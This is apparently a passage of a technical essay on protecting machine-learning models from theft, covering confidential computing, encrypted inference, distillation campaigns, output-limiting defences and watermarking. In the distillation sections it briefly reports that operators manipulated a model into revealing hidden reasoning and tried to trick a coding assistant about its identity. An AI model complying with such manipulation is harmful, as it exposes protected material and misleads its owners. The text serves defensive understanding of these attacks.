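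A customer with a server in its own building faces none of these obstacles. It can open the case, try as often as it likes and replace anything it breaks. Putting that server's processor on an approved list doesn't help, because the customer controls the approved machine. Confidential mode still forces a thief to attack the hardware instead of just copying a file, which may be enough to stop a customer's administrator from running one licence on several machines. An owner shouldn't rely on it against a competitor willing to spend weeks and a few thousand dollars to steal the model.

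The company that sells a model for spotting faults in machine parts has to choose between these two settings. If its customers' servers already have GPUs with a confidential mode, and cost $200,000 a year, the additional capacity at a 3% loss costs

$200,000 × (1 ÷ 0.97 − 1) ≈ $6,200 a year,

or about $18,600 over three years. A protection that stopped two thirds of thefts would be worth up to $120,000 over the same period, which leaves ample money for the engineering. With stock software and a 30% loss, the additional capacity would cost about $257,000, more than twice what the protection is worth.

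Whether confidential mode would stop two thirds of thefts depends on who the thieves are. If the company worries mainly about hackers and careless administrators, it can leave the model on the customers' premises. If it worries about a customer that wants to build a rival product, it should run the model in a guarded data centre and have customers send their photographs there. Confidential mode could make this easier for customers to accept, because it also hides the photographs from the data centre's operator and lets customers use attestation to check what the company's software does with the photographs.

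## Computing on weights that stay encrypted

An owner who uses confidential mode has to trust the chip maker and whoever holds the server. Cryptography can remove much of the need for that trust, because a machine can add and multiply numbers it cannot read. In homomorphic encryption, the machine calculates directly on encrypted numbers. In secure multi-party computation (MPC), several machines each hold a share of every number, and a single share is meaningless on its own. Both methods work, but a language model with 7 billion weights takes minutes to produce one token this way. MOSAIC, a system from July 2026, runs a model ten times that size at about two tokens a second, with the help of a trusted GPU.

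### Multiplying a hidden weight by an input

Most homomorphic schemes rely on Learning with Errors (LWE), the problem that ArrowCloak's designers wrongly appealed to. Suppose the weight is 3, the input is 2, and the owner's secret key is 17. Every step keeps only the remainder after division by 1,000.

1. The owner picks a random number, 123, and multiplies it by the key. The result is 2,091, which leaves 91.
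2. The owner adds 100 times the weight and a small random error, 2. This gives 91 + 300 + 2 = 393.
3. The machine receives 123 and 393 and multiplies both by the input, which gives 246 and 786.
4. The owner computes 786 − 246 × 17 = −3,396, which leaves 604. Dividing by 100 and rounding gives 6.

The machine has multiplied 3 by 2 without decrypting the 3. The multiplication also doubled the error from 2 to 4, and if later steps pushed it past 50, the result would round to the wrong number. Real schemes use hundreds or thousands of secret numbers, because anyone could guess a single small key. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* points out that without the remainder step, an attacker can usually find the secret by ordinary curve fitting.

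In MPC, the owner could split the weight 3 into 40 and 63, which add up to 103, and keep only the last two digits of each sum. One server gets 40 and the other gets 63. If both servers may know the input, say 2, each multiplies its share by 2, which gives 80 and 126. These add up to 206, and the last two digits give the answer, 6. According to *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug--Target Interaction Prediction* (2026), multiplying a shared number by a public one needs no communication, but multiplying two shared numbers requires a round of messages.

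Protecting the weights usually requires the second, slower kind of multiplication. As in TEESlice, the intermediate values would give the weights away, so the servers must hide them as well. They use random numbers prepared in advance, say 5, 7 and their product 35, which they also hold only as shares. The servers publish the weight minus 5, which is −2, and the input minus 7, which is −5. Nobody knows the random numbers, so these differences reveal nothing. Each server then uses its shares to compute its part of

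35 + (−2) × 7 + (−5) × 5 + (−2) × (−5) = 6.

### Who can read the weights

The same cryptography can protect different things, depending on who holds the keys and shares.

| Arrangement | Who can read the weights | What the other parties learn |
|---|---|---|
| Customer sends an encrypted input to the owner's server | Owner's server | The customer learns the answer, and the server learns nothing about the input |
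| Owner splits weights, and customer splits inputs, among several servers | Only the owner | The customer learns the answer, and a single server learns nothing |
| Customer sends a hidden input to a server with a public model | Everyone | The server learns nothing about the input |
| Trusted GPU hands disguised weights and inputs to untrusted GPUs | Owner and trusted GPU | The untrusted GPUs learn neither |

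Many recent systems belong in the third row and don't address theft. *CipherGenome* (Yang and Liu, 2026) protects genetic data that a hospital sends to rented GPUs, but the model's weights are public. *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) lets a customer run the 70-billion-weight Llama 2, whose weights are also public, with 179 MB of local storage instead of 140 GB.

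Running the model on encrypted inputs at the owner's server keeps the weights from the customer, but an ordinary API does too, and it is faster. Encryption can help the owner indirectly, because a bank that refuses to send its records outside might accept a service that cannot read them. The owner would then not have to install the model on the bank's own server. The weights remain readable on the owner's server, however, so this arrangement does not stop a cloud operator from copying them.

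Splitting the weights into shares held by different servers protects them from any single operator, provided that the owner chooses operators who won't collude. Two servers rented from the same company would offer little protection, because its administrators could add the shares together. *Mosformer* (Cheng, Xia and colleagues, 2025) splits both inputs and weights among three servers and also guards against a server that deviates from the agreed steps.

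These methods don't allow a phone to run a secret model by itself. If the weights are encrypted, the answer is encrypted too. Giving the phone the key would let it decrypt the weights, so the phone would have to send every answer to the owner for decryption. *From Models to Services* (2026) notes that all the cryptographic systems it reviews require the provider to take part in the calculation.

### What makes the calculation slow and less accurate

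Homomorphic schemes handle addition and multiplication well, but a language model also needs exponentials and other curved functions. Designers usually replace these with polynomials, which use only addition and multiplication. For example, 1 + x + x²/2 approximates eˣ. At x = 1 it gives 2.5 instead of 2.72, which may be good enough, but at x = 5 it gives 18.5 instead of 148. Longer polynomials stay accurate over a wider range but need more multiplications, each of which uses up some of the room for errors. In CKKS, a common scheme for neural networks, the machine has to restore that room repeatedly in a slow step called bootstrapping.

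Yang and Liu avoid both problems by letting the customer decrypt each layer's result, apply the curved function exactly and encrypt the output. An owner who wants to keep the weights secret can't use this method, because the customer would see the intermediate values.

Encrypted numbers also take up more space. Each token in CipherGenome required 31.3 MB of network traffic, or 8.94 MB if the customer had downloaded part of the data in advance. A text of 1,024 tokens still needs

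1,024 × 8.94 MB ≈ 9,150 MB,

or about 73 seconds over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection. The whole calculation took less than 7 seconds when the machines were close together. Designers save space by packing many numbers into one ciphertext, but then reordering them becomes expensive. *MOAI*, a homomorphic system for language models, removes some of this reordering, yet its designers still describe the computing overhead as a major bottleneck.

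These systems convert weights and inputs to whole numbers before calculating. The rounding this involves does less damage than the approximated functions can. In Yang and Liu's tests, the encrypted model agreed with a high-precision version on the most likely next token 94.3% of the time, compared with 94.4% for ordinary 16-bit inference.

### How long an answer takes

For small image classifiers, homomorphic encryption is slow but usable. NeuJeans, a 2024 system, classified ordinary photographs in a few seconds each on a GPU. Language models take much longer, and in 2025 THOR took about ten minutes to process 128 tokens with BERT base, also on one GPU. Both systems hide the weights from the customer but leave them readable on the server.

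PUMA, which splits everything among three servers, was the first system tested on a model with 7 billion weights. It took about five minutes per token, according to *From Models to Services*, so a 100-token answer would take more than eight hours. That test assumed that the servers follow the agreed steps. Most other tests used models no larger than about the size of BERT.

Newer results for larger models are not much better. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026) combine homomorphic encryption with a TEE in Bifrost. They project that inference would take 60 seconds for a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion weights and 283 seconds for Llama 3 with 8 billion, which is close to PUMA's five minutes.

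A measurement by Yang and Liu gives an idea of the cost without a GPU. One part of their model contains

3 × 3,072 × 8,192 = 75,497,472 weights,

and CKKS took at least 49 seconds to process one token with it on an ordinary processor. At that rate a 7-billion-weight model would need well over an hour per token. CipherGenome processed 1,024 tokens with a 15-billion-weight model in 5 to 24 seconds, but it could do so only because the weights were public.

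### MOSAIC and Maverick

MOSAIC, by Chiang, Zingg, Kostiainen and Capkun, tries to keep the speed of ordinary GPUs without revealing the weights to them. A trusted GPU, for example one in confidential mode, disguises the weights and inputs, sends the large multiplications to untrusted GPUs and corrects the results. Weight obfuscation divides the work the same way, but its masks either took too much computation to remove or were too easy for an attacker to filter out.

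LWE offers a way around that dilemma. A mask can combine a pattern that takes little compute with small random errors, so that it looks random to anyone without the secret. The trusted side removes the pattern and tolerates the errors. MOSAIC relies on LWE and a related problem, Learning Parity with Noise (LPN).

*Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) describes a rival system that uses LPN to hide inputs from a server with a public model. The customer takes a large public table G and secretly combines a few of its columns, in random proportions, into a mask Ge, where e lists the proportions and is zero for every other column. LPN is the assumption that nobody can efficiently tell such a mask from random numbers. For weights M, the system calculates the table MG in advance, so the customer can find the mask's effect on the output by combining the same few columns of MG.

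Maverick chooses from far more columns than an input has entries, so an attacker can't filter them out the way they can filter out TransLinkGuard's ten stored noise patterns. The choice of table still matters. Merbaum and colleagues found that an earlier scheme, which also derived new masks from a reusable public structure, could leak information about the input.

They compared their system with MOSAIC on Qwen2.5-72B, a language model with about 72 billion weights.

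| | MOSAIC | Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| Hides the weights from untrusted GPUs | Yes | No |
| Hides the inputs | Yes | Yes |
| Detects false results | No | Yes |
| Untrusted H200 GPUs | 3 | 1 |
| Trusted side's time per token | 43 ms | 19–27 ms |
| Speed of producing tokens | At most about 2 a second | 10–12 times MOSAIC's |

MOSAIC's disguised weights took up about 290 GB, or 4 bytes per weight, twice the model's normal size at 16 bits. An H200 has 141 GB of memory, so two could not hold them. The untrusted GPUs spent 479 ms on each token, so a 100-token answer would take at least 48 seconds.

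The comparison comes from MOSAIC's competitors and favours Maverick in one respect. It leaves out the time Maverick needs to prepare its masks, while MOSAIC creates its masks during the request. But even a much faster Maverick would not keep an owner's weights secret, because its server multiplies by the unencrypted weights.

Both systems need the trusted and untrusted GPUs to be close together. Maverick exchanges messages for every large multiplication. If a model with 80 layers needed four exchanges per layer, a connection with a 10 ms round trip would add

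80 × 4 × 10 ms = 3.2 seconds per token.

MOSAIC also adds noise to its results, which creates a small risk of errors. According to a summary on zkSecurity's news site, MOSAIC matched ordinary 16-bit inference on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. This single test on short tasks doesn't rule out errors that build up over long answers, so an owner should compare long outputs with those from ordinary inference before using MOSAIC.

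For most owners with access to a confidential GPU, MOSAIC has little advantage. At 16 bits, the same model takes up about 145 GB and fits on one NVIDIA Blackwell GPU. Running it there in confidential mode reduces throughput by a few percent and requires no untrusted GPUs. MOSAIC is worth considering only if the model is too large for the trusted GPUs the owner can get, and it still fails if someone breaks into the trusted GPU.

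### Whether the hard problems are still hard

The security of these systems depends on certain mathematical problems being hard to solve. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a new quantum algorithm, found by its AI model Claude, for Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, which are versions of LWE with additional algebraic structure. Many homomorphic schemes use these versions because the structure makes the schemes faster. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, concluded that Ring-LWE and Module-LWE can no longer be considered hard for quantum computers.

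The attack is far from practical. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by cryptographers who saw the results early, estimates that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against the weakest of the current encryption standards. Anthropic found no faster attack on unstructured LWE and no faster attack using ordinary computers. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that three accompanying papers support the security of this type of encryption.

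That reassurance applies less directly to homomorphic encryption. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the attack gains its advantage only when the algebraic ring has an extremely large degree. The standards use degrees of 256 to 1,024, and CipherGenome uses 256. CKKS often uses 32,768 or 65,536, so it needs its own estimate of how much computation the attack would take.

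Other attacks on LWE are mainly of theoretical interest so far. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE* (Hu, 2026) introduces a method that runs on ordinary computers in time that grows roughly as 2 to the power of n ÷ ln ln n, where n is the number of secret values. The divisor is only about 1.9 when n is a thousand and 2.6 when n is a million. In *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, Smart (2026) used ChatGPT to derive an attack on structured LWE from AI's recent refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but does not present the attack as practical.

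There is no known comparable advance against LPN. The US National Security Agency also issued a warning in early December, but according to *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026), it concerned separate weaknesses found by researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI. As of December 5, nobody had publicly broken any encryption in use.

Future quantum computers are a smaller worry for a model owner than for a hospital. A thief could copy encrypted weights now and decrypt them in fifteen years, but the model would probably be worthless by then, while patient records would still be sensitive.

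The more immediate danger is a mistake in the system built on these problems. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026) used AI agents to find failures in eight published cryptographic constructions, and none of the failures required solving the underlying hard problem. MOSAIC is only a few months old, so an owner should have specialists examine its design and code before using it to protect valuable weights.

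### Models that can tolerate the delay

Homomorphic encryption and MPC suit small models whose users can wait seconds or minutes for an answer. The company that sells a model for spotting faults in machine parts could offer them to customers who refuse to send out readable photographs. If an encrypted photograph took five seconds, one GPU could process

86,400 ÷ 5 = 17,280 photographs a day.

At $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, that GPU would cost between $39,000 and $79,000 over three years. This is less than the $120,000 the protection is worth, but the additional capacity for confidential mode costs only about $18,600. The company would choose encryption only for customers who don't trust protected hardware, and only for occasional inspections, since five seconds per part is too slow for a busy production line.

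At ten minutes per text, one GPU running a model like BERT base could process 144 texts a day, which might be enough to review a few confidential contracts overnight. A chatbot needs to produce several tokens a second to keep up with a reader. Among the systems that hide the weights, only MOSAIC comes close to that speed, and it does so with a design that assumes a GPU can be trusted.

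## Limiting what can be learned from the model's answers

A thief who can't read a model's weights can still train a surrogate model on its answers. Encryption and protected hardware don't prevent this, because the thief uses the model as any customer would. In 2026, American AI developers and three US government agencies accused Chinese companies of copying language models this way, and one developer counted more than 44 million exchanges. An owner can make such copying slower and more expensive, but any answer useful to a customer is also useful for training.

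### How a thief turns answers into a model

Researchers call the imitation of a model through its answers query-based extraction. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *CREDIT*, note that it costs very little compared with training the original model from scratch. With language models, the usual name for training on another model's answers is distillation. A computer adjusts the surrogate's weights to reduce its disagreement with the protected model, for example

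loss = −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability that the protected model gives to answer i, and qᵢ is the surrogate's probability for the same answer.

The more detail the protected model returns, the fewer queries the thief needs. If the model returns "fox 70%, dog 25%, car 5%" instead of only "fox", the thief also learns that the picture looks a little like a dog. With ten classes, a label contains at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits of information, so 500 labels contain at most about 1,660 bits, or 208 bytes. The surrogate has to get the rest of its ability from the thief's own pictures and a public base model.

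A good base model can greatly reduce the number of queries needed. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a public Qwen model with 32 billion weights on 1,000 questions with step-by-step reasoning from Google's Gemini. The model then solved 15 of 30 problems from a mathematics competition, up from 8. Training took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs, which would cost $10 to $21 at the hourly prices Denain and Wu assume.

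A weaker base model gains less from training on another model's answers. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace et al., 2023) found that models trained on ChatGPT's answers picked up its style but improved little on tasks that those answers did not cover. This is compatible with the Qwen result if the Qwen model already had most of the mathematical ability and the 1,000 examples mainly taught it to use it.

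A thief can also have the surrogate attempt problems and the protected model correct its attempts. When Alibaba used this method to distill one of its Qwen3 models into a smaller one, the smaller model scored 74.4% on the same competition, compared with 55.0% when it learned only from finished answers. An outsider lacks Alibaba's full access to the larger model's probabilities but can still ask a chatbot to grade the surrogate's work.

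### Why small query budgets prove little

Zhang and colleagues' black-box attacker, limited to fewer than 500 queries for CIFAR-10 (1% of the training set), reached only 19.88% accuracy. But Oliver and colleagues reached 79.74% with 4,000 labelled pictures. A thief could probably come close to that result by getting 4,000 labels from the protected model, which is right about 96% of the time. If the service charged $1.50 per thousand pictures, the labels would cost $6.

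The comparison is rough because the networks and training methods differed, but it suggests that eight times as many queries could raise the black-box baseline from about 20% to nearly 80%. A test that allows very few queries can show that a TEE hides the weights, but it provides almost no evidence of how well a company with money and patience could imitate the model.

### The campaigns against American language models

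Suspicions of large-scale copying go back at least to 2024, when Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to the Chinese company DeepSeek take large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, according to Just Security. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave detailed numbers for three companies. In June, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) reported on a letter in which Anthropic accused a fourth company, Alibaba. The table shows Anthropic's figures for its Claude models.

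| Company accused | Announced | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | Over 150,000 | Part of about 24,000 |
| Moonshot AI | February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds of the 24,000 |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | Over 13 million | Part of about 24,000 |
| Alibaba | June 2026 | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 |

Most of these exchanges concerned programming and the use of software tools. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

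Such a campaign is cheap for a large developer. If each of MiniMax's exchanges produced 2,000 tokens at $15 per million, the list price of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the answers would cost

13,000,000 × 2,000 × $15 ÷ 1,000,000 = $390,000.

Even if long prompts multiplied the bill by ten, it would be less than 3% of the $142 million MiniMax spent on R&D computing in the first nine months of 2025.

Three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, joined the accusations on September 8, 2026. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say these companies have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They accuse Moonshot AI of using Claude Fable 5 to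 train Kimi K3, its best-known model, and MiniMax of trying to trick Anthropic's programming assistant into believing it was a MiniMax product. By the middle of 2026, according to CyberInsider's summary, Z.AI had also copied answers from Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 that ran to billions of tokens.

China's Foreign Ministry called the accusations unfounded. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.AI did not immediately respond to questions, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The Commerce Ministry did not deny that distillation takes place. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-owned Global Times, quotes the ministry's argument that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones.

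The evidence is uneven. Anthropic says it identified the companies through network addresses, payment patterns and account data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Shen (2026) reported in July, in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, that researchers saw no evidence for the claims about Kimi K3. The advisory also contains dates that can't be right. The agencies write that DeepSeek copied several models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025.

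It is also unclear how much the copied answers contributed. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude, at 2,000 tokens each, would come to 300 million tokens, or about 0.002% of the 14.8 trillion on which it pre-trained its V3 model. Even that small share could still have mattered, since 1,000 good examples made a large difference in *s1*. Large-scale copying very probably took place, but how good the Chinese models would have been without it can't be determined from the published numbers.

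### Where lawful distillation ends

Anthropic notes that developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. They may also use another company's model if its licence permits this. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* gives the example of Thinking Machines, an American company that pre-trained its Inkling model itself, then used data from Moonshot's open Kimi K2.5 for the first stage of fine-tuning. Using answers from GPT or Claude in the same way would have broken their owners' terms.

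The dispute is therefore about permission. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it accuses the companies of using false accounts to get around that restriction. The advisory doesn't separate permitted from unpermitted copying as clearly, since its list of models that Moonshot copied includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released openly under a licence that allows such use.

An owner may have few legal remedies even when the terms are clear. Breaking them is a breach of contract, but it is hard to sue an anonymous account or a company abroad. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in June that US export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the US government's plan would worry Chinese developers much. A company with a few known customers is in a better position, because it can use each contract to forbid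 training on the model's answers and knows whom to sue.

### Returning labels without scores

The simplest defence is to return less information with each answer. An image classifier can give only its top label and leave out the scores, and a language model's API can withhold the probabilities of the words the model considered. This doesn't make the answers less accurate, and it blocks attacks that need exact numbers. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used such numbers to calculate the last layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20, and OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs.

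Honest users may still want the model's confidence scores. For example, a factory inspector might want to check by hand every part the model is less than 90% sure about. Instead of the score, the owner could return a second label, "sure" or "unsure", which adds at most one bit of information to each answer.

Withholding scores raises the number of queries a thief needs but does not stop a thief who can afford them. The effect is even smaller for chatbots, because a long answer contains far more information than a label. The campaigns Anthropic described in February collected ordinary text.

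### Hiding the reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer. The results of *s1* suggest that this text is especially valuable for training other models, so developers often hide it or show only a summary. Users then find it harder to spot where the model went wrong, although hiding the steps doesn't make the answer less accurate.

In July 2026, somebody got around this defence at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* explains that the operators manipulated the model into reproducing the hidden text in a visible form, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or entering its databases. *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI first noticed the activity on July 1 and stopped it on July 28, by which time it involved 15,000 users. OpenAI banned accounts, fixed the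 bug and warned that other developers' models had the same weakness. It blamed people working for Moonshot AI for a core part of the campaign but gave no evidence.

A thief may not need the original reasoning. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek used accounts to ask Claude to write out the steps that could have led to a finished answer. These steps may differ from what the model computed, but they can still be used to train a surrogate to solve similar problems. An owner who refuses such requests must also refuse students and others who want an explanation.

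### Limiting queries and checking identities

A rate limit caps how many queries an account may send in a given period. It doesn't affect the accuracy of the answers, though it can interrupt customers with a lot of legitimate work. Its weakness is that a thief can open more accounts. Alibaba's alleged campaign lasted 45 days, so each account sent an average of

28,800,000 ÷ (25,000 × 45) ≈ 26 queries a day.

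A busy office worker might send as many prompts. On July 24 and 25, OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users, an average of four each. No limit on prompts per user that honest customers would accept could have stopped either campaign.

Identity checks are meant to make it harder to open many accounts. Anthropic has tightened them on the sign-up routes that fraudsters exploited most, which are those for schools, security researchers and start-ups. But distillers can buy access from resellers, which mix the distillers' queries with those of unrelated customers. One reseller controlled more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced any that Anthropic banned. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe similar services, called transfer stations, that hide where requests come from. They also describe systems that automatically switch to another route when a provider blocks one.

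The checks work better for a business with few customers. The company that sells a model for spotting faults in machine parts could verify each customer in person and set a limit based on the number of parts they produce. But a customer that photographs 5,000 parts a day would still collect 1.25 million labelled photographs in 250 working days through ordinary queries. The company has to rely on its contract, rather than a rate limit, to protect its investment in labelled photographs from legitimate customers.

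### Recognising suspicious queries

Developers can also look for patterns across accounts. Anthropic searches for large numbers of similar prompts that target one valuable skill, and for accounts that share payment methods or act at the same times. The US agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage. They also urge developers to share information with cloud providers and resellers, because a campaign spread over several services may look harmless to each one.

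Detection leaves honest users' answers unchanged unless the owner acts on a false alarm. False alarms can be common even with a good detector. Suppose distillers control 25,000 of a service's 10 million accounts, and the detector finds 90% of these but wrongly flags 1% of the others. It then flags 22,500 distillers' accounts and 99,750 honest users' accounts. Fewer than one in five flagged accounts belong to a distiller, so automatically banning them all would be a serious mistake.

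Detection also takes time, and the thief keeps any answers already collected. OpenAI needed almost four weeks to stop the July campaign. Anthropic caught MiniMax before MiniMax released the model it was training, but Anthropic had counted more than 13 million exchanges by the time it published its findings. A thief who varies the prompts and spreads them over months will be even harder to find.

### Altering the answers

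An owner can give suspected distillers slightly worse answers instead of banning them. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend this, and Anthropic is developing ways to make Claude's outputs less useful for training without affecting legitimate customers. A ban alerts distillers, who can then open new accounts. If they don't notice that the answers are worse, they waste money training on poor data.

Random errors are the easiest to add but also easy to remove. If a classifier adds noise of about 10 percentage points to each score, a thief can send the same picture 100 times and average the results, which reduces the typical error to

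10 ÷ √100 = 1 percentage point.

The owner can prevent this by always adding the same error to the same picture, but then the thief can change the picture slightly between queries. Larger errors protect better but harm honest users. Shen and colleagues face the same trade-off with noise that helps an owner recognise a copy later. Doubling the noise in their method quarters the upper limit on the information another model can share with the protected one, but it also makes the protected model less useful.

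More targeted changes to the answers do less damage. In *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025), Savani, Trockman and colleagues changed how a language model chooses its words. Its reasoning still tended to reach the right answer, but other models learned much less from being trained on it. Stronger changes, however, reduced the protected model's own accuracy. The owner also has to guess what kind of model the thief will train.

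The US agencies report that the Chinese companies already use quality checks to detect altered answers. A thief can check mathematics by computer, run the programs the model writes, or compare answers from several providers, then discard the bad ones. False alarms are also worse here than with a ban, because an honest user may never find out that an answer was subtly wrong. Owners should therefore not alter medical or financial advice, and should alter other answers only for accounts they have strong evidence against.

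### Models that run without a connection

Most of these defences depend on queries passing through the owner's server. When a model runs offline on a phone, the owner can't see the queries or compare them across users. The app can count the answers it gives, but whoever controls the phone can reset the counter, restore an earlier copy of the app's data or install the app on several phones. TEESlice processed 58 images a second in one test, and at that speed an attacker could collect 30,000 labels in less than nine minutes.

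A TEE can protect the counter from tampering if it also runs the part of the model that produces the answer and can detect attempts to restore old data. It still can't stop a thief from using several phones. The model's owner could require the app to request permission from a server after every 1,000 answers, which would bring back identity checks and a limit for each customer. But the app could then give at most 1,000 answers offline, and offline use is one of the main reasons to put a model on a phone. Removing the scores also works offline, but only if the part of the model that computes them runs inside the TEE. Otherwise the phone's owner can read them from memory before the app reduces them to a label.

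## Marking a model so that a stolen copy can be recognised

A thief can get a working surrogate by patiently querying the model despite limits on its answers, or by defeating its encryption or protected hardware. The owner then needs evidence that the thief's model came from the protected one. A watermark can provide that evidence if the owner added it before the theft. A fingerprint is behaviour that the model already has and unrelated models lack, so recording it does not change the model's accuracy.

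### Watermarks written into the weights

Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, hid a 256-bit message in one layer of an image classifier. The owner needs a secret key, which is a table X of random numbers with one row for each bit. To read bit j, the owner multiplies each of the layer's weights w by the matching number in row j and adds up the products:

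bⱼ = 1 if Σᵢ Xⱼᵢwᵢ ≥ 0, otherwise bⱼ = 0.

Suppose the weights w are 0.2, −0.1 and 0.4. The key row (2, −1, 0.5) gives 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.7, so the bit is 1. The row (1, 2, −1) gives 0.2 − 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.4, so the bit is 0. In the real scheme, w is a list of 576 or more numbers, each an average over the layer's filters.

The developer writes the message by adding a penalty for wrong bits to the training loss. Training then finds weights that classify pictures well and contain the message. The marked model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.03%, compared with 91.96% for an unmarked one. The owner of a finished model can add the mark by fine-tuning. Changing the weights without any training lowered accuracy to 89.43% by the time all the bits were correct.

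With a random key, an unrelated model matches about half of the message's 256 bits. The main drawback is that the owner needs the suspect model's weights to read the message.

### Watermarks taught as secret questions and answers

Other watermarks can be checked using only the suspect model's answers. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a well-known scheme in which the owner collects pictures unrelated to the model's task, gives each a random label and fine-tunes the model until it has learned them. In a language model, the watermark is a secret prompt with a fixed reply. The test in *Construction-Driven Injection* (2026) is whether the suspect model's answer begins with that reply.

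Suppose the owner has taught a ten-class model 100 secret pictures with random labels. An unrelated model has a one in ten chance of matching each label, so the owner should expect 10 matches, usually give or take 3. The probability of at least 60 matches is

P = Σ C(100, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 60 to 100, ≈ 2 × 10⁻³⁴.

C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k pictures out of 100. Even 28 matches would happen by chance only about once in three million tests, so the evidence would still be strong if a thief erased most of the pairs. The calculation holds for any unrelated model, however it reacts to strange pictures, but only if the owner drew the labels at random.

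Marking a model by teaching it wrong or meaningless answers can make it less accurate. When Shen and colleagues tested this scheme on CIFAR-10, one network's accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points and another's by 32.9. They had to rebuild the scheme from its published description, so a better implementation might reduce accuracy less. An owner should measure the drop in accuracy before releasing a marked model.

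### Fingerprints

A classifier's decision boundary separates inputs that it labels differently. Two independently trained models usually give the same label to a clear picture of a cat, but they may differ on one that looks halfway between a cat and a dog. A method called IPGuard shifts ordinary pictures in small steps until they lie near the protected model's boundary. The owner stores these pictures with the labels the model gives them, and later checks whether a suspect model gives the same labels, as an exact copy would.

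Fine-tuning a stolen model moves its decision boundary, so another method looks for pictures that can still identify the copy afterwards. The owner trains several surrogate copies of the protected model and several unrelated models, then searches for altered pictures that fool the protected model and its surrogates but not the unrelated models. This makes the fingerprint more reliable, but training the additional models takes more computation.

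A third method, dataset inference, tests whether the suspect model makes unusually confident predictions on the owner's training examples. It can wrongly flag an independent model trained on similar data. In Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, an independent model scored 90.0% on this measure, higher than the 72.8% of the lowest-scoring copy. Newer fingerprints may do better. *SIF* (2026), which covers models that process both pictures and text, reports no matches on unrelated models. However, those models came from other families, so they were easier to tell apart from a copy than an independent model with the same public base would be.

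The column directions that helped attackers undo weight obfuscation can also help an owner recognise a copy of the model. HuRef, one of the fingerprints cited in *The Shape of Ownership* (2026), uses the stable direction of a language model's weights. Another, REEF, compares the intermediate values that two models compute for the same texts. Both require access to the suspect model's internals. *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures* (2026) addresses the harder case where the owner can only send the model questions.

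A common origin doesn't prove theft. If two companies honestly fine-tune the same public base model, their weights will be very similar. The owner should therefore subtract the public weights from both models and compare only what each company's fine-tuning added.

### Marking models already in apps

Many app developers never mark their models, so Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *THEMIS*, propose that app stores do it for them. The obstacle is that a TensorFlow Lite model in an app is read-only. The phone's software can run it but can't train it, and Google's old tool for converting such models back to an editable format no longer works. THEMIS gets around this in four steps:

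1. It extracts the model from the app. If the model is encrypted, THEMIS copies the decrypted version from memory while the app runs.
2. It uses Google's published description of the file format to generate code that loads every part of the model into an editable form and can save it again.
3. It adds a small pattern to pictures of one class, assigns them a wrong label and calculates new weights that make the model give that label.
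4. It puts the marked model back into the app.

The third step needs no training because it changes only the last layer, which computes T = HW + b. H contains the values entering the layer and T the scores for each class. For every marked picture, THEMIS swaps two scores. If the model gave "dress" 9 points and "coat" 2, the new target T′ gives "dress" 2 and "coat" 9. The new weights are then

W′ = H⁺(T′ − b),

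where H⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of H, which gives the best fit if no exact solution exists.

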